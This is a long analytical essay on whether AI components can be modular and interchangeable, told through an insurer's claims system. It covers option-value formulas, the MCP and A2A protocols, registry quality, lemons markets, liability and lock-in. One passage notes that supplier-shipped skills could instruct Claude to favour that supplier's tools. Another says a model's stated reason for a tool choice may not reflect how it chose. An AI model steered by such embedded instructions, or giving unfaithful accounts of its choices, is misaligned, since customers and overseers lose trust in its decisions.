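Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, illustrates the benefit of modules with a computer made of four parts: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Engineers redesign all four, and each new design is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. Suppose the drive and the screen turn out better, and the board and the packaging worse. With an integrated design, the company has to take all four changes or none and gains nothing either way, whereas with a modular design it can keep just the two improvements and gain $40.

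That is only one of 16 possible outcomes. Across all 16, the integrated design gains an average of $15, because it comes out ahead only when at least three of the four redesigns succeed. The modular design gains an average of $10 per part, or $40 in total.

Baldwin and Clark's general version replaces the coin toss with a bell curve. Takizawa (2003), in *Coordination Costs and the Optimal Partition of a Product Design*, sets it out formally. Let X be the value of a redesign compared with the existing design. X follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. The company adopts the redesign if X is positive and otherwise keeps what it has, so

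expected gain = E[max(0, X)] = σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now split the design into j equal modules whose redesigns succeed or fail independently. The variances of independent modules add up to the variance of the whole, σ². Each module therefore has a variance of σ² ÷ j and a standard deviation of σ ÷ √j. There are j of them, so

expected gain = j × 0.4 × (σ ÷ √j) = 0.4σ × √j

Splitting the design multiplies the expected gain by the square root of the number of modules. Four modules double it and nine triple it. (In the coin-toss example, four modules did better than double because the outcomes didn't follow a bell curve.)

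Suppose σ is $100,000 for a year's improvements to the insurer's whole claims system. The expected gain is about $39,900 with one integrated system, $79,800 with four equal components and $119,700 with nine. The entire gain comes from being able to reject bad redesigns. An insurer that had to adopt every redesign would expect to gain nothing, however many components it had.

For the same reason, uncertainty increases the value of a modular design. The insurer can try an unknown start-up's fraud detector on old claims and, if it does badly, lose only the cost of the trial. A modular design also makes it practical to try several versions of one part. A second independent attempt at a module raises the expected gain from 0.40 to 0.68 standard deviations. Each of the insurer's four components has a standard deviation of $50,000, so a second attempt at one is worth about $14,100, and the insurer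 should pay for it only if it costs less.

The formula's main weakness in practice is that σ is hard to estimate. A trader can use past prices to estimate how much a share price varies, but there are no market prices showing what redesigned fraud detectors turned out to be worth. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for forecasting profits.

### What the divisions cost

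*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) calculates the net value of each module from its uncertainty, the cost of experimenting with it and its visibility, roughly how much of the system a change to it would disturb. It adds up these values and subtracts the cost of creating the modular design. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) points out that this cost usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules and interfaces.

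If each of n components had to work directly with every other, there would be (n² − n) ÷ 2 connections to build and test. Suppose each connection costs the insurer $3,000 a year.

| Components | Expected gain | Cost of connections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39,900 | $0 | $39,900 |
| 2 | $56,400 | $3,000 | $53,400 |
| 4 | $79,800 | $18,000 | $61,800 |
| 6 | $97,700 | $45,000 | $52,700 |
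| 9 | $119,700 | $108,000 | $11,700 |

Four components are best here, and nine are much worse than one. But if good design rules mean that each component only has to follow a shared record format, at $3,000 per component, nine components cost $27,000 and leave a net gain of $92,700. The insurer would still have to test the whole system after each swap. In Takizawa's model, too, fewer and larger modules are generally better when coordination between teams is expensive or when redesigns are unlikely to change much.

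Designers also have to find the right places to divide a system. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated designs made of many yes-or-no choices, some of which affected how well others worked. Dividing a design into too few modules slowed its improvement and could leave it stuck with an inferior solution. Dividing it into too many was worse, because each improvement upset other modules, and in the extreme case the design never got better. So a designer who is unsure should probably choose fewer modules.

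Intel's Itanium chip is a real example. As many as 500 engineers and programmers worked on it, in separate groups that didn't know exactly how their modules would fit together. When they combined the modules in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing. A new manufacturing process solved the size problem. The engineers then began speeding up slow signals, and found that a small change to one module could disrupt the timing of others and create work for several hundred people.

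### When values do not add up

The square-root result assumes that a system's value is the sum of its modules' values. Baldwin explains when this is reasonable by contrasting platforms with step processes. A platform, such as a games console, has optional extras. Each game adds its own value, and a bad one does no harm because nobody has to buy it. In a step process, such as steelmaking, every step is necessary and the slowest one limits the output.

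The insurer's claims process is mostly a sequence of steps. If the document reader can handle 500 claims an hour, the fraud detector 300, the cost estimator 200 and the letter writer 400, the system handles 200. Doubling the document reader's speed adds nothing, while a faster cost estimator could raise the output to 300, the fraud detector's limit. Quality works in a similar way, since an excellent cost estimator is no help with an invoice that the document reader has misread. The insurer can still reject a bad replacement component, but a good one's value depends on the other components. Queues between the steps can absorb temporary delays, though customers then wait longer.

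The formula also assumes that modules succeed or fail independently. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, call this assumption convenient but unrealistic. They find that splitting adds nothing when the modules are perfectly correlated and equally risky, unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason. For equal modules with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the multiplier becomes

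√(j ÷ (1 + (j − 1)ρ))

With no correlation, the expected gain grows by a factor of √j. With a correlation of 0.5, nine modules increase it by only 34% instead of tripling it. The correction may be large for AI. If suppliers build all of an insurer's components from the same open model, a new version of that model may improve or harm them all together. The insurer would then gain little from choosing each component separately.

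Clark had studied how carmakers develop new models before the book *Design Rules* set out the theory of modules. *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007), a review of this research, reports Clark's conclusion that firms need to worry about integration whenever a product's performance is more than the sum of its components' performance. In the mid-1980s, Japanese carmakers needed an average of 1.7 million engineering hours for a new car, while American carmakers needed 3.1 million. Suppliers did 51% of the engineering in Japan and 14% in America. But the Japanese firms involved suppliers early in the design work, while the American firms relied mostly on standard parts and arm's-length contracts. An insurer could likewise get excellent results from specialist suppliers who fit their components closely to each other, and then find that it can't replace any of them.

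### Tasks that resist division

Ngo makes a more fundamental objection, that some tasks have no good place to divide. The example is writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo formed that impression through conversations and reading, and it kept changing during the writing. Ngo can't see how one service could have understood the ideas while another wrote about them.

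Ngo accepts that a very capable AI system might have modules. The human brain has lobes, but nobody specified what each lobe does or what should pass between them. Ngo argues that people aren't clever enough to find the best divisions, so a system whose interfaces people can understand will perform worse than one that learned its own internal connections.

The narrow interface that makes a component easy to replace also limits the information it can receive from other components. The insurer's claims record, for example, has fields for the date, the cause and the amount. If a customer mentions that the upstairs neighbours had builders in that week, the remark fits none of these fields, although it might determine who has to pay. A single model that reads the letter and makes the decision could use the remark. The insurer could add a free-text field, but the interface would then allow anything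 that can be written, and a replacement component would be much harder to test.

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, rejects the comparison between AI and a market of specialists. People specialise and trade because learning is slow and nobody can copy another person's skill. According to the essay, an AI system that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant parameters as if copying a file. Separate specialists would then have no more reason to trade than the two halves of a brain. The essay adds that the same few frontier models are already the best at nearly every task AI does well, with minor exceptions such as Go.

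Other exceptions include chess and some medical images. Copying a skill is also less like copying a file than the essay suggests, because today's adapters work only on copies of the model they were made for. That still favours a company with one large model, which can use every adapter it trains in every copy.

In the comments below the essay, a reader objects that even a universal model needs the facts of a particular job, and that supplying them makes it a specialist. Others point out that the supplied material eventually fills the model's context window, and that some of it is secret. The essayist replies that one model could hold the knowledge for many jobs and switch between them. The essayist also expects most jobs to need little special knowledge, since people usually become competent at them within six months to three years. Even if the critics are right that a model needs job-specific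 facts, their argument only shows that an insurer needs separate instructions and records for each task. The insurer could still give these to copies of the same general model.

General models also have option value, because a company can give them new jobs. An insurer can narrow a general-purpose model to reading invoices with a page of instructions or some fine-tuning, but it would have to train what amounts to a new model to turn a fraud detector into a letter writer. If the insurer starts selling travel cover, a general model can probably read foreign hospital bills on the first day, while a specialist document reader may need hundreds of examples first. Baldwin and Clark's basic formula includes the option to replace a component but not the option to give it a new job, so it understates the case for a general model whenever the insurer's work is likely to change.

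### Small innovations and large products

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson defends separate services against Ngo and other critics. Hanson had already argued that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, so one AI project is unlikely to leap far ahead of the others. The essay asks whether tasks come in large lumps, meaning sets of tasks that separate services would do much less efficiently. Hanson thinks the critics assume too readily that they do, and compares them to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms.

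Economists usually analyse the size of firms as a series of decisions to make something or buy it. A firm tends to do better by making things itself when they need close coordination with its main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. For everything else, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expects AI services to follow a similar pattern, and points out that novices overestimate how easy it is to build large programs without much internal structure. Some of the pressure towards size in the technology industry has little to do with efficiency. Hanson's examples include the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

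The make-or-buy test makes sense for the insurer, and its result varies by component. But the shift to general-purpose models contradicts Hanson's expectations about tasks, perhaps partly because the costs that keep firms small, such as managing and motivating thousands of people, have no close equivalent inside a neural network.

Hanson could still be right about innovation, because small innovations don't require small products. Cars improve through thousands of minor inventions, and people still buy whole cars, because manufacturers build the inventions into the next year's version. Developers of general-purpose models can do the same with a better training method or cleaner data. A component supplier benefits from a small innovation only if it can sell the improvement well before the next general model includes it. That is most likely when the improvement depends on something the developers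 can't easily get, such as an insurer's investigation files.

### The computer industry as a test

Computers are the standard example of modular design beating integrated design. In the early 1960s, companies had to design each new computer from the ground up. Clark and Baldwin, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), say that supporting older systems and programs was becoming a nightmare and that only new systems could use new technology. IBM responded with System/360, a family of computers built to common design rules. Customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs, and disk drives and printers connected to all the machines in standard ways.

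Other firms soon began selling drives that plugged into the same connections, without IBM's permission. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and about four in five of them made modules instead of whole computers. IBM eventually won most of the resulting lawsuits, but by then its customers expected open connections.

The division went further with the personal computer. IBM bought the processor for its 1981 PC from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and companies such as Compaq built compatible machines. Baldwin reproduces an account of the change by Andy Grove, who ran Intel. In 1980, firms such as IBM, DEC and Wang made most of what went into their computers. By the mid-1990s, different companies competed to supply chips, computers, operating systems and applications. A buyer could combine one of each into a system for about $2,000, though getting it to work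 might take some effort.

This history supports the theory, but it covers only one industry, and computer parts differed from AI components. Computers combined electronics, magnetic storage and mechanical devices, which each improved at their own pace. Customers therefore gained a lot from being able to replace the disk drive alone. But many AI components rely on the same technology, and sometimes on the same base model. Engineers could also specify exactly what a disk drive had to do, whereas nobody can fully specify what makes a good letter to a customer.

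The most important difference is that a better language model may be able to do the jobs of the components around it, whereas no improvement to a disk drive ever enabled it to print. When technology allowed one computer part to absorb others, engineers often integrated them, merging more and more circuits into single chips even as the industry around the chips was breaking up. Judging by this record, separate AI components are most promising when they do something a language model does badly or expensively.

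### Where to divide an insurance claim

The insurer's payment rules are the easiest part to separate, because applying a $500 excess and a policy limit is arithmetic that ordinary software can do exactly. Any program that passes the same tests can replace the old one.

The fraud detector also works well as a separate component. It turns a fixed record into a score, it can use a different technology from the language models around it, and the insurer can compare two detectors on the same past claims. It depends mainly on the cost estimator, because an inflated invoice is a sign of fraud. The insurer can run the estimator first and add its figure to the record. The estimator needs only a list of repairs and a location, and the insurer can check its figures against what builders charged.

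The document reader is easy to build as a separate component, but it drops every fact that has no field in the record. Keeping the original documents attached to the claim would help, as long as a later component or person reads them when a claim is unusual.

The letter writer is the hardest component to separate. If it receives only "refuse" and the number of a policy clause, it can't respond to the customer's argument or mention the neighbours' builders. It needs the reasons for the decision and most of what the document reader saw. Having one general-purpose model read the papers and write the reply would make more sense, with a separate fraud detector, cost estimator and payment program for it to call on. This design still has four components, but the general model handles the tasks that are hard to separate, and the other three need to exchange only a little information with it.

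The insurer can test a proposed division before signing any contracts. It can have the same model decide each of 1,000 past claims twice, once from the record alone and once with all the original papers. If 20 decisions change, staff can examine those claims and work out what the missing information would have cost. The insurer can then compare that cost with what it expects to gain from being able to replace the parts.

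## How a market for interchangeable components could develop

An insurer that has decided where to divide its claims process still needs other firms to sell it the parts. It has to find the parts, tell good ones from bad ones, connect them, pay for them and recover its losses when they fail. By late 2026, the industry has made a lot of progress on connecting parts but rather little on judging their quality and assigning liability.

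### Connecting the parts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely adopted standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A supplier runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the application a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The insurer's system might find a tool called "score_claim" that needs a date, a cause and an amount. The system sends the tool's name and those three values, and the server returns a result. Any application that follows the protocol can do the same, so the supplier doesn't have to build a separate connection for every customer.

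Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of its software kits have passed 700 million, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads overstate use because automated systems often fetch the same package every time they rebuild a program. Tool calls are a better measure. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), although the article doesn't give the number of calls for either month.

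Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a whole job to another. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate work to it. The insurer's system could ask a surveyor's agent for a report on a damaged ceiling and let that agent decide how to produce it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. Huawei, for example, uses it so that its phone assistant can pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

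Neither inventor still controls its standard. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with MCP as one of three founding projects (Linux Foundation, 2025). A2A moved to the new foundation in August. Its top-tier members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, and David Nalley, a director at Amazon Web Services, chairs the governing board (Nalley, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026). By October the foundation had 305 members, including a Canadian bank and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

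Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that putting the A2A and MCP standards together could push the industry towards modular systems that work with any model. The standards' sponsors would benefit only partly from this shift. A company that sells a general-purpose model gains when outside tools are easy to attach to it, which is mostly what MCP provides, but loses when customers can easily replace the model.

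Standards also change. The July 2026 version of MCP stopped relying on sessions, in which a server remembers earlier messages from the same application. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any available machine can answer it. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) acknowledges that developers will have to do some work to migrate, and says that features marked for retirement will keep working for at least twelve months. That is reasonable notice for a software company, but an insurer with ten suppliers has to make sure that all ten upgrade in time.

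### Finding a part that works

Developers can look for components in several kinds of catalogue. The official MCP registry and many independent directories list servers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected servers from 17 marketplaces, one of which had nearly 18,000 entries. Companies that sell general models also run their own catalogues. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. Hugging Face is the main library for whole models.

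Many of the entries don't work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on August 22, up from 16,548 in mid-July. Afsar then drew 400 at random from those that run on the user's own computer and come from one popular package library, and tried to start each of them once:

- 195 servers, or 48.8%, started and answered correctly.
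- 150 failed to complete the opening exchange, and Afsar classes these as servers that never start.
- 53 needed a password or other credentials.
- 2 were no longer available.

A few might have succeeded on a second attempt. The sample also came from a part that makes up about 30% of the registry, so the rest could be better or worse. Servers that run on the supplier's machines have their own problems. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of such servers, found that the number it could confirm fell by 41.6% between two scans within 72 hours.

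Low barriers to entry explain some of this. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out that anyone from a large company to a hobbyist may publish an MCP server that follows the specification, so quality varies. Thousands of abandoned experiments don't necessarily make a registry bad, since app stores and code libraries have them too. But the insurer can't assume that each of the 24,135 entries is a potential supplier.

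### When buyers cannot judge quality

A component that runs may still do its job badly, and sellers usually know more about its quality than buyers do. The economist George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970 using the example of used cars, where a bad one is called a "lemon."

Suppose a good fraud detector is worth $0.60 per claim to the insurer and costs its supplier $0.40 per claim to provide. A bad one is worth $0.10 and costs $0.02. If half the detectors on sale are good and the insurer can't tell which, it will pay no more than the average value, $0.35. The good suppliers lose money at that price and leave. The insurer then realises that only bad detectors remain and pays at most $0.10. In general, if q is the share of good detectors, the good suppliers stay only if

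0.60q + 0.10(1 − q) ≥ 0.40

which means that at least 60% of the detectors have to be good.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the argument to agents that choose other agents from public directories. Sellers write the descriptions of their own agents, called agent cards, and have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Asking an agent how good it is doesn't help much, because language models' assessments of their own competence are unreliable. The usual methods for handling faulty software don't help much either, because they detect components that have crashed or broken the rules, while a bad agent can promptly return a fluent wrong answer in the right format.

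*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in such a market. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, for ten rounds each. In every round they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". The researchers varied the share of lemons and the information participants saw. Some saw nothing about the systems, others saw each system's accuracy score, and one group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which determined how well the system performed on new cases.

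Participants who had no information about the systems delegated too little when lemons (bad systems) were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing only the accuracy score helped people avoid lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in their number, though it shrank when lemons dominated. Participants with full information also avoided lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% of what they could have earned.

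The experiment gives some reason to think simple labels would help, but it can't show whether good suppliers would leave the market, because the researchers fixed the pool of systems. If real buyers also keep delegating when most systems are bad, bad components would keep selling, and the market may not collapse as Akerlof's theory predicts.

The theory is also weaker where buyers can test before they buy. But comparing fraud detectors on past claims costs money, so a large insurer will do it and a small one may not. Even the large insurer would miss some faults, because some of the frauds that a detector misses are never discovered. Economists call something a credence good when the buyer can't judge it even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary.

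### Labels, certificates and reputations

The standard remedies are signals that a bad seller can't afford to copy, tests that reveal what a seller would rather hide, and reputation. A supplier of fraud detectors could signal quality by promising to refund an insurer for every false alarm above an agreed rate, which would ruin a supplier with a poor detector.

Most of the checks in today's catalogues don't measure quality. Signed agent cards, which A2A introduced in March, let a buyer confirm who is behind an agent. The Model Context Protocol Blog publishes conformance results for the official software kits, such as a 100% pass rate for the Ruby kit. These tests show that the software follows the protocol, but a fraud detector could pass all of them and still score claims at random.

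Afsar found that the 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a serious fault in its schema. But 58.8% of the tools lacked the optional notes that indicate whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. Suppliers followed the part of the standard that software needs to connect, but often left out information that would help a buyer use the tool safely.

Independent testers could fill this gap. Erlei and colleagues review evidence from other markets, where prominent hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and moved customers towards the better ones. However, public report cards for hospitals led some providers to avoid risky patients. A fraud-detector supplier with a published accuracy score might likewise turn away insurers whose claims are hard to assess, to protect its score.

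A certificate would also go out of date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope when servers change, gathered 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, or about 18 versions each. But an 89-day study that Afsar cites found that only 8.6% of servers rewrote their descriptions. A tester would therefore need to check an approved component again after each significant update, and the supplier would have to announce those updates honestly.

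### Payment and liability

Payment is the easier of these two problems. Most suppliers of models and tools already charge by the call, the token or the month, and an insurer can pay these bills like any others. When an agent chooses its own suppliers, the seller also has to know that the agent is allowed to spend its owner's money. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding this authorisation to A2A through the Agent Payments Protocol, which covers purchases by one agent from another. MCP servers can also pause and prompt a person to confirm a purchase.

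Liability is harder because a component's mistakes can cost far more than the component earns. Suppose a document reader earns $0.001 per call and makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 calls, and each mistake costs the insurer $500. A million calls would bring the supplier $1,000 and cause $50,000 of losses. A supplier could not accept full liability at that price, so it will limit its liability in the contract, perhaps to the fees it has received.

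Errors are also hard to trace to a single component. If the reader misreads a date, the fraud detector flags the claim because of that date, and the letter writer turns the flag into a firm refusal, all three suppliers can show that their components met the specification. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that in markets for expert services, negligence is often impossible to prove even against one human expert. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, says accountability for agents' actions is one of the questions its members are asking.

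The insurer could pay one firm to assemble the components and take responsibility for the result. That firm would need enough money to pay for large mistakes and enough business to spread the risk. This favours big software companies and the developers of general models, who could offer one product with one guarantee. Unless insurers or industry bodies create standard terms for shared liability, the legal risk of buying components separately may offset some of the savings.

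### Compatible connections, different behaviour

Even a trustworthy, working component may be a poor substitute for another, because two fraud detectors can use the same protocol and still produce scores that mean different things. Suppliers can now send instructions with their tools, which may help. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes "skills", written procedures that Claude loads when it needs them. A fraud-detector supplier could include a skill that explains how to interpret its scores and when to ask for more evidence. This would make the first installation easier and prevent some misunderstandings.

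It could make replacement harder, though. Skills may contain procedures tailored to one customer's organisation, and they come from the supplier's server. If the insurer spends a year refining such a procedure with one supplier, it may have to start again with the next. Skills also let suppliers influence the general model that calls them. For example, a supplier could instruct Claude to prefer that supplier's tools. Diario TI observes that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews the instructions.

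Larger platforms also share connections but keep everything else separate. *Ungovernable By Definition*, a commentary on the agent platforms that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched in September, finds that all three use MCP but differ in their chips, models, markets and rules about where data may be stored. A tool supplier can reach customers on each platform with much the same server, but the standard is far less help to a customer moving an entire claims system between platforms.

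### The cost of leaving a supplier

Some switching costs come from experience. After a year with one model, the insurer's staff know which invoices it misreads and which instructions it fails to follow. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how such experience affects a developer's decision about openness (how much information and how many tools it publishes to help people adapt its model).

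The economic model has two periods. In the first, a single developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness. A customer, called the deployer, pays to adapt the developer's model and use it in a product. The more people use the product, the more the deployer learns, and the cheaper it becomes to adapt the same family of models again. In the second period, a rival developer appears. Everything the first developer published also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, so the openness that helped attract the deployer also makes it easier for the deployer to switch to the rival.

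The first developer's best strategy depends on how strong the learning is:

| Learning | Licence fee | Openness | Customer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | Leaves for the rival |
| Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Very strong | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

When the customer learns little from experience, keeping the customer isn't worth the effort, so the developer publishes everything and charges as much as it can. When the customer learns more, the developer withholds some information to make leaving harder. When the customer learns a great deal, that experience is the main thing that makes leaving hard, so the developer can publish more. It also lowers the fee so that the customer starts learning as early as possible.

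A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer hope to keep the customer, so it stops offering a low fee. The higher fee may discourage adaptation more than the extra information encourages it. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them when they switch.

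Subsidies can have a similar effect. A subsidy that makes AI cheaper to use may lead the developer to publish less and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, leaving the customer worse off. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits everyone in the model except whoever pays for it.

These results are about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how strong such learning is in practice. The basic model also assumes that the quality of the underlying models stays the same, but customers may switch to a much better new model regardless of what they have learned. Still, MCP only makes reconnecting easier, and only the insurer can make its experience portable. The main lesson is that the insurer should own its test cases, corrected examples and records of past failures, and keep them in a form that works with any supplier.

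A component maker faces the same problem with the base model it builds on. Xu and colleagues point out that Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without making it downloadable. A firm that had built its specialist models on Llama could keep using Llama, but it couldn't move them to Muse Spark.

### Platforms that compete with their suppliers

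A platform owner can also push suppliers out by copying their products or recommending its own. Anthropic runs a marketplace where other companies offer connectors for Claude, and it also sells specialised products such as Claude Security and Claude Science. Datafloq's *Claude Motion, Interactive Apps and Install as App* argues that software companies must now decide whether Claude is a way to reach customers or a competitor. It can be both, just as a supermarket sells other companies' food brands and competes with them through its own.

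This problem is more serious than in a supermarket because the general model may choose the supplier itself. If the insurer asks an assistant to check a claim for fraud, the assistant decides whether to do the work alone or call an outside detector, and which detector to call. The platform's owner can also see which tools customers use most and train the next model to do those jobs. This is not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else unfairly favours its own products, but a supplier would find such favouritism hard to detect, since a model's choice of tool may change for many innocent reasons.

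Competition policy has so far treated access as the main condition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises on economic policy, argues that plug-and-play AI can lower the cost of entering a market. For example, a start-up can add a chatbot to its financial software without training a model. Citing work by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the OECD adds that this benefit may depend on broad, affordable and non-discriminatory access.

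That condition would help a firm that builds on another company's general model. It would do less for a firm that sells a rival component, which also needs fair placement in the catalogue, fair treatment by the model that chooses tools, and some assurance that the platform won't use its sales data against it. A regulator could ask a platform to record why its assistant chose one tool over another, though the assistant's explanation may not reflect how it made the choice. It would be more reliable to compare how often the assistant picks each of several equally good tools.

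### A market inside a single system

An insurer could also let a market decide which component handles each step. Qi, Su and colleagues built a small market of this kind in June 2026 (*Economy of Minds*). Each agent has a condition that activates it, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance of money. At each step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent collects a reward if the task succeeds.

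In this invented example, a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn, and a correct answer earns a reward of 10:

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 | 7 | +2 | +2 |
| Verifier | 7 | None | +3 | −7 |

After a wrong answer, only the verifier loses money. If the executor keeps producing work that leads to wrong answers, verifiers that pay 7 for it go bankrupt. Eventually nobody pays that much, and the executor loses money too. Losses therefore reach components earlier in the chain without a manager having to assign blame.

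Every agent also pays a regular rent, so an agent that never acts runs out of money. The system deletes bankrupt agents and adds new ones. It creates these by either correcting a failed agent's instructions or slightly changing a rich agent's. A new agent bids a little more than its competitors the first time it is eligible, which guarantees it one trial.

Qi and colleagues compared these economies, whose agents each had limited tools, roles or output, with agents that had full access to the task.

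| Test | Economy, average | Economy, best | Agents with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average, 5.0% best |

The paper's headline result for mathematics compares the economy's best run, which scored 57.0%, with the single agent's 51.9%. The economy's average was eight points below the single agent's score. That average may understate the economy's performance, because the researchers averaged over stages of training for the science test, and if they did the same for mathematics, the average includes populations that were still learning. The single agent's score also comes from other researchers' published work, so the two may not have been tested on the same questions.

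The economy's average was higher on the other two tests, but each had only 20 tasks. In financial research, its average lead was equivalent to one and a half tasks. The economy had a clearer advantage in two engineering tests. In chip design, its average score for energy use and delay was 9% better than a single agent's using the same model. In planning data transfers between cloud regions, its three attempts had an average cost of 673, compared with 930 for an evolving coding agent.

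Replacing bankrupt agents with corrected ones seems to have mattered more than the auction. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction from the financial test, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, or by about one task. When they removed the replacement step, it fell to 26.0%. An insurer could replace failing agents and learn from their mistakes without a market.

The agents in each economy share one language model and differ only in their instructions, so the experiment tests a market in roles rather than in separate models from competing firms. In another result, a generalist with access to every tool failed to take over from the specialists, but it had the same underlying ability as they did and longer, vaguer instructions. A general-purpose product usually has more ability than the small specialist models it competes with, so the result is limited evidence of how such a product would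 fare.

Real suppliers would also set their own prices. The bids here never change, and the researchers found that fixed bids worked better than the alternatives they tried, including bids that depended on an agent's wealth. Earlier work on such economies had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles. Cartels are another danger, because payments within a group cancel out and the group can support an unhelpful member as long as it makes money overall from outside. A firm that sold the insurer both the executor and the verifier could keep an unhelpful one in use this way.

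Finally, the system needs a reliable score at the end of each task. The benchmarks provided one, but an insurer may learn only months later, or never, that a refusal was wrong. Until then, the market would pay components for answers that merely looked right.

### Three ways the market could turn out

Suppliers could build most specialist components on a few general models. The components could come from independent makers with their own models and data. Or general products could absorb the jobs, leaving little for anyone else to sell. Each outcome would leave different traces:

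| Outcome | Signs to look for | Who would profit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists built on a few general models | Most new specialists share a few base models; one faulty update affects many suppliers | Developers of base models, cloud companies, chipmakers and firms that adapt models |
| Open market of independent parts | Buyers replace parts within weeks without rebuilding the system; independent test scores move sales; suppliers use different base models | Specialists with rare data, testers, and buyers who can bargain |
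| Absorption into general products | Outside tools supply data but no longer make judgements; catalogues shrink or fill with the platform's own tools | Developers of general products |

Popular adoption figures do not show most of these signs. MCP use could grow under any of the three outcomes, since a call to a rival's fraud model and a call to the insurer's own customer database both count as tool calls. The first companies to supply skills for Claude, including Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian, mainly connect it to their own software and their customers' data. They sell something a general model needs, and only a few of the tools in such catalogues are specialist models that could replace part of that model.

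Model libraries point towards the first outcome. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Many may have no users, but the number shows how cheaply people can make a specialised model once they have a general one to copy. Thousands of specialised models could therefore compete with one another while still depending on a handful of developers. If Alibaba stopped publishing its newest models, as Meta did with Muse Spark, many of the models built on Qwen would slowly fall behind.

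Evidence for an open market would have to come from purchases. A researcher could ask a few hundred insurers how often they replaced a component last year, how long it took, whether the new part used a different base model, and how many decisions changed afterwards. Frequent, quick replacements that changed few decisions would be good evidence that the parts were interchangeable. If insurers rarely replaced components, the researcher would have to find out whether they were satisfied with the ones they had or unable to switch.

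The risk of absorption becomes clearer when a platform launches its own version of a successful tool. If the original supplier still has most of its customers a year later, it probably has something the platform can't easily reproduce, such as claims records or a willingness to pay for mistakes. A supplier that only packaged a general model's existing ability in a convenient form is likely to lose its customers.

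## Whether AI would stay narrow without rules

Narrow AI could become less common because customers may prefer products that do more. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether AI would stay limited if developers were free to choose. That debate began with whether AI systems should act or only advise, rather than how many subjects they should cover.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a non-profit that expected advanced AI to consist of agents with their own goals. Karnofsky thought it had neglected a safer possibility. The relevant passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver can ignore.

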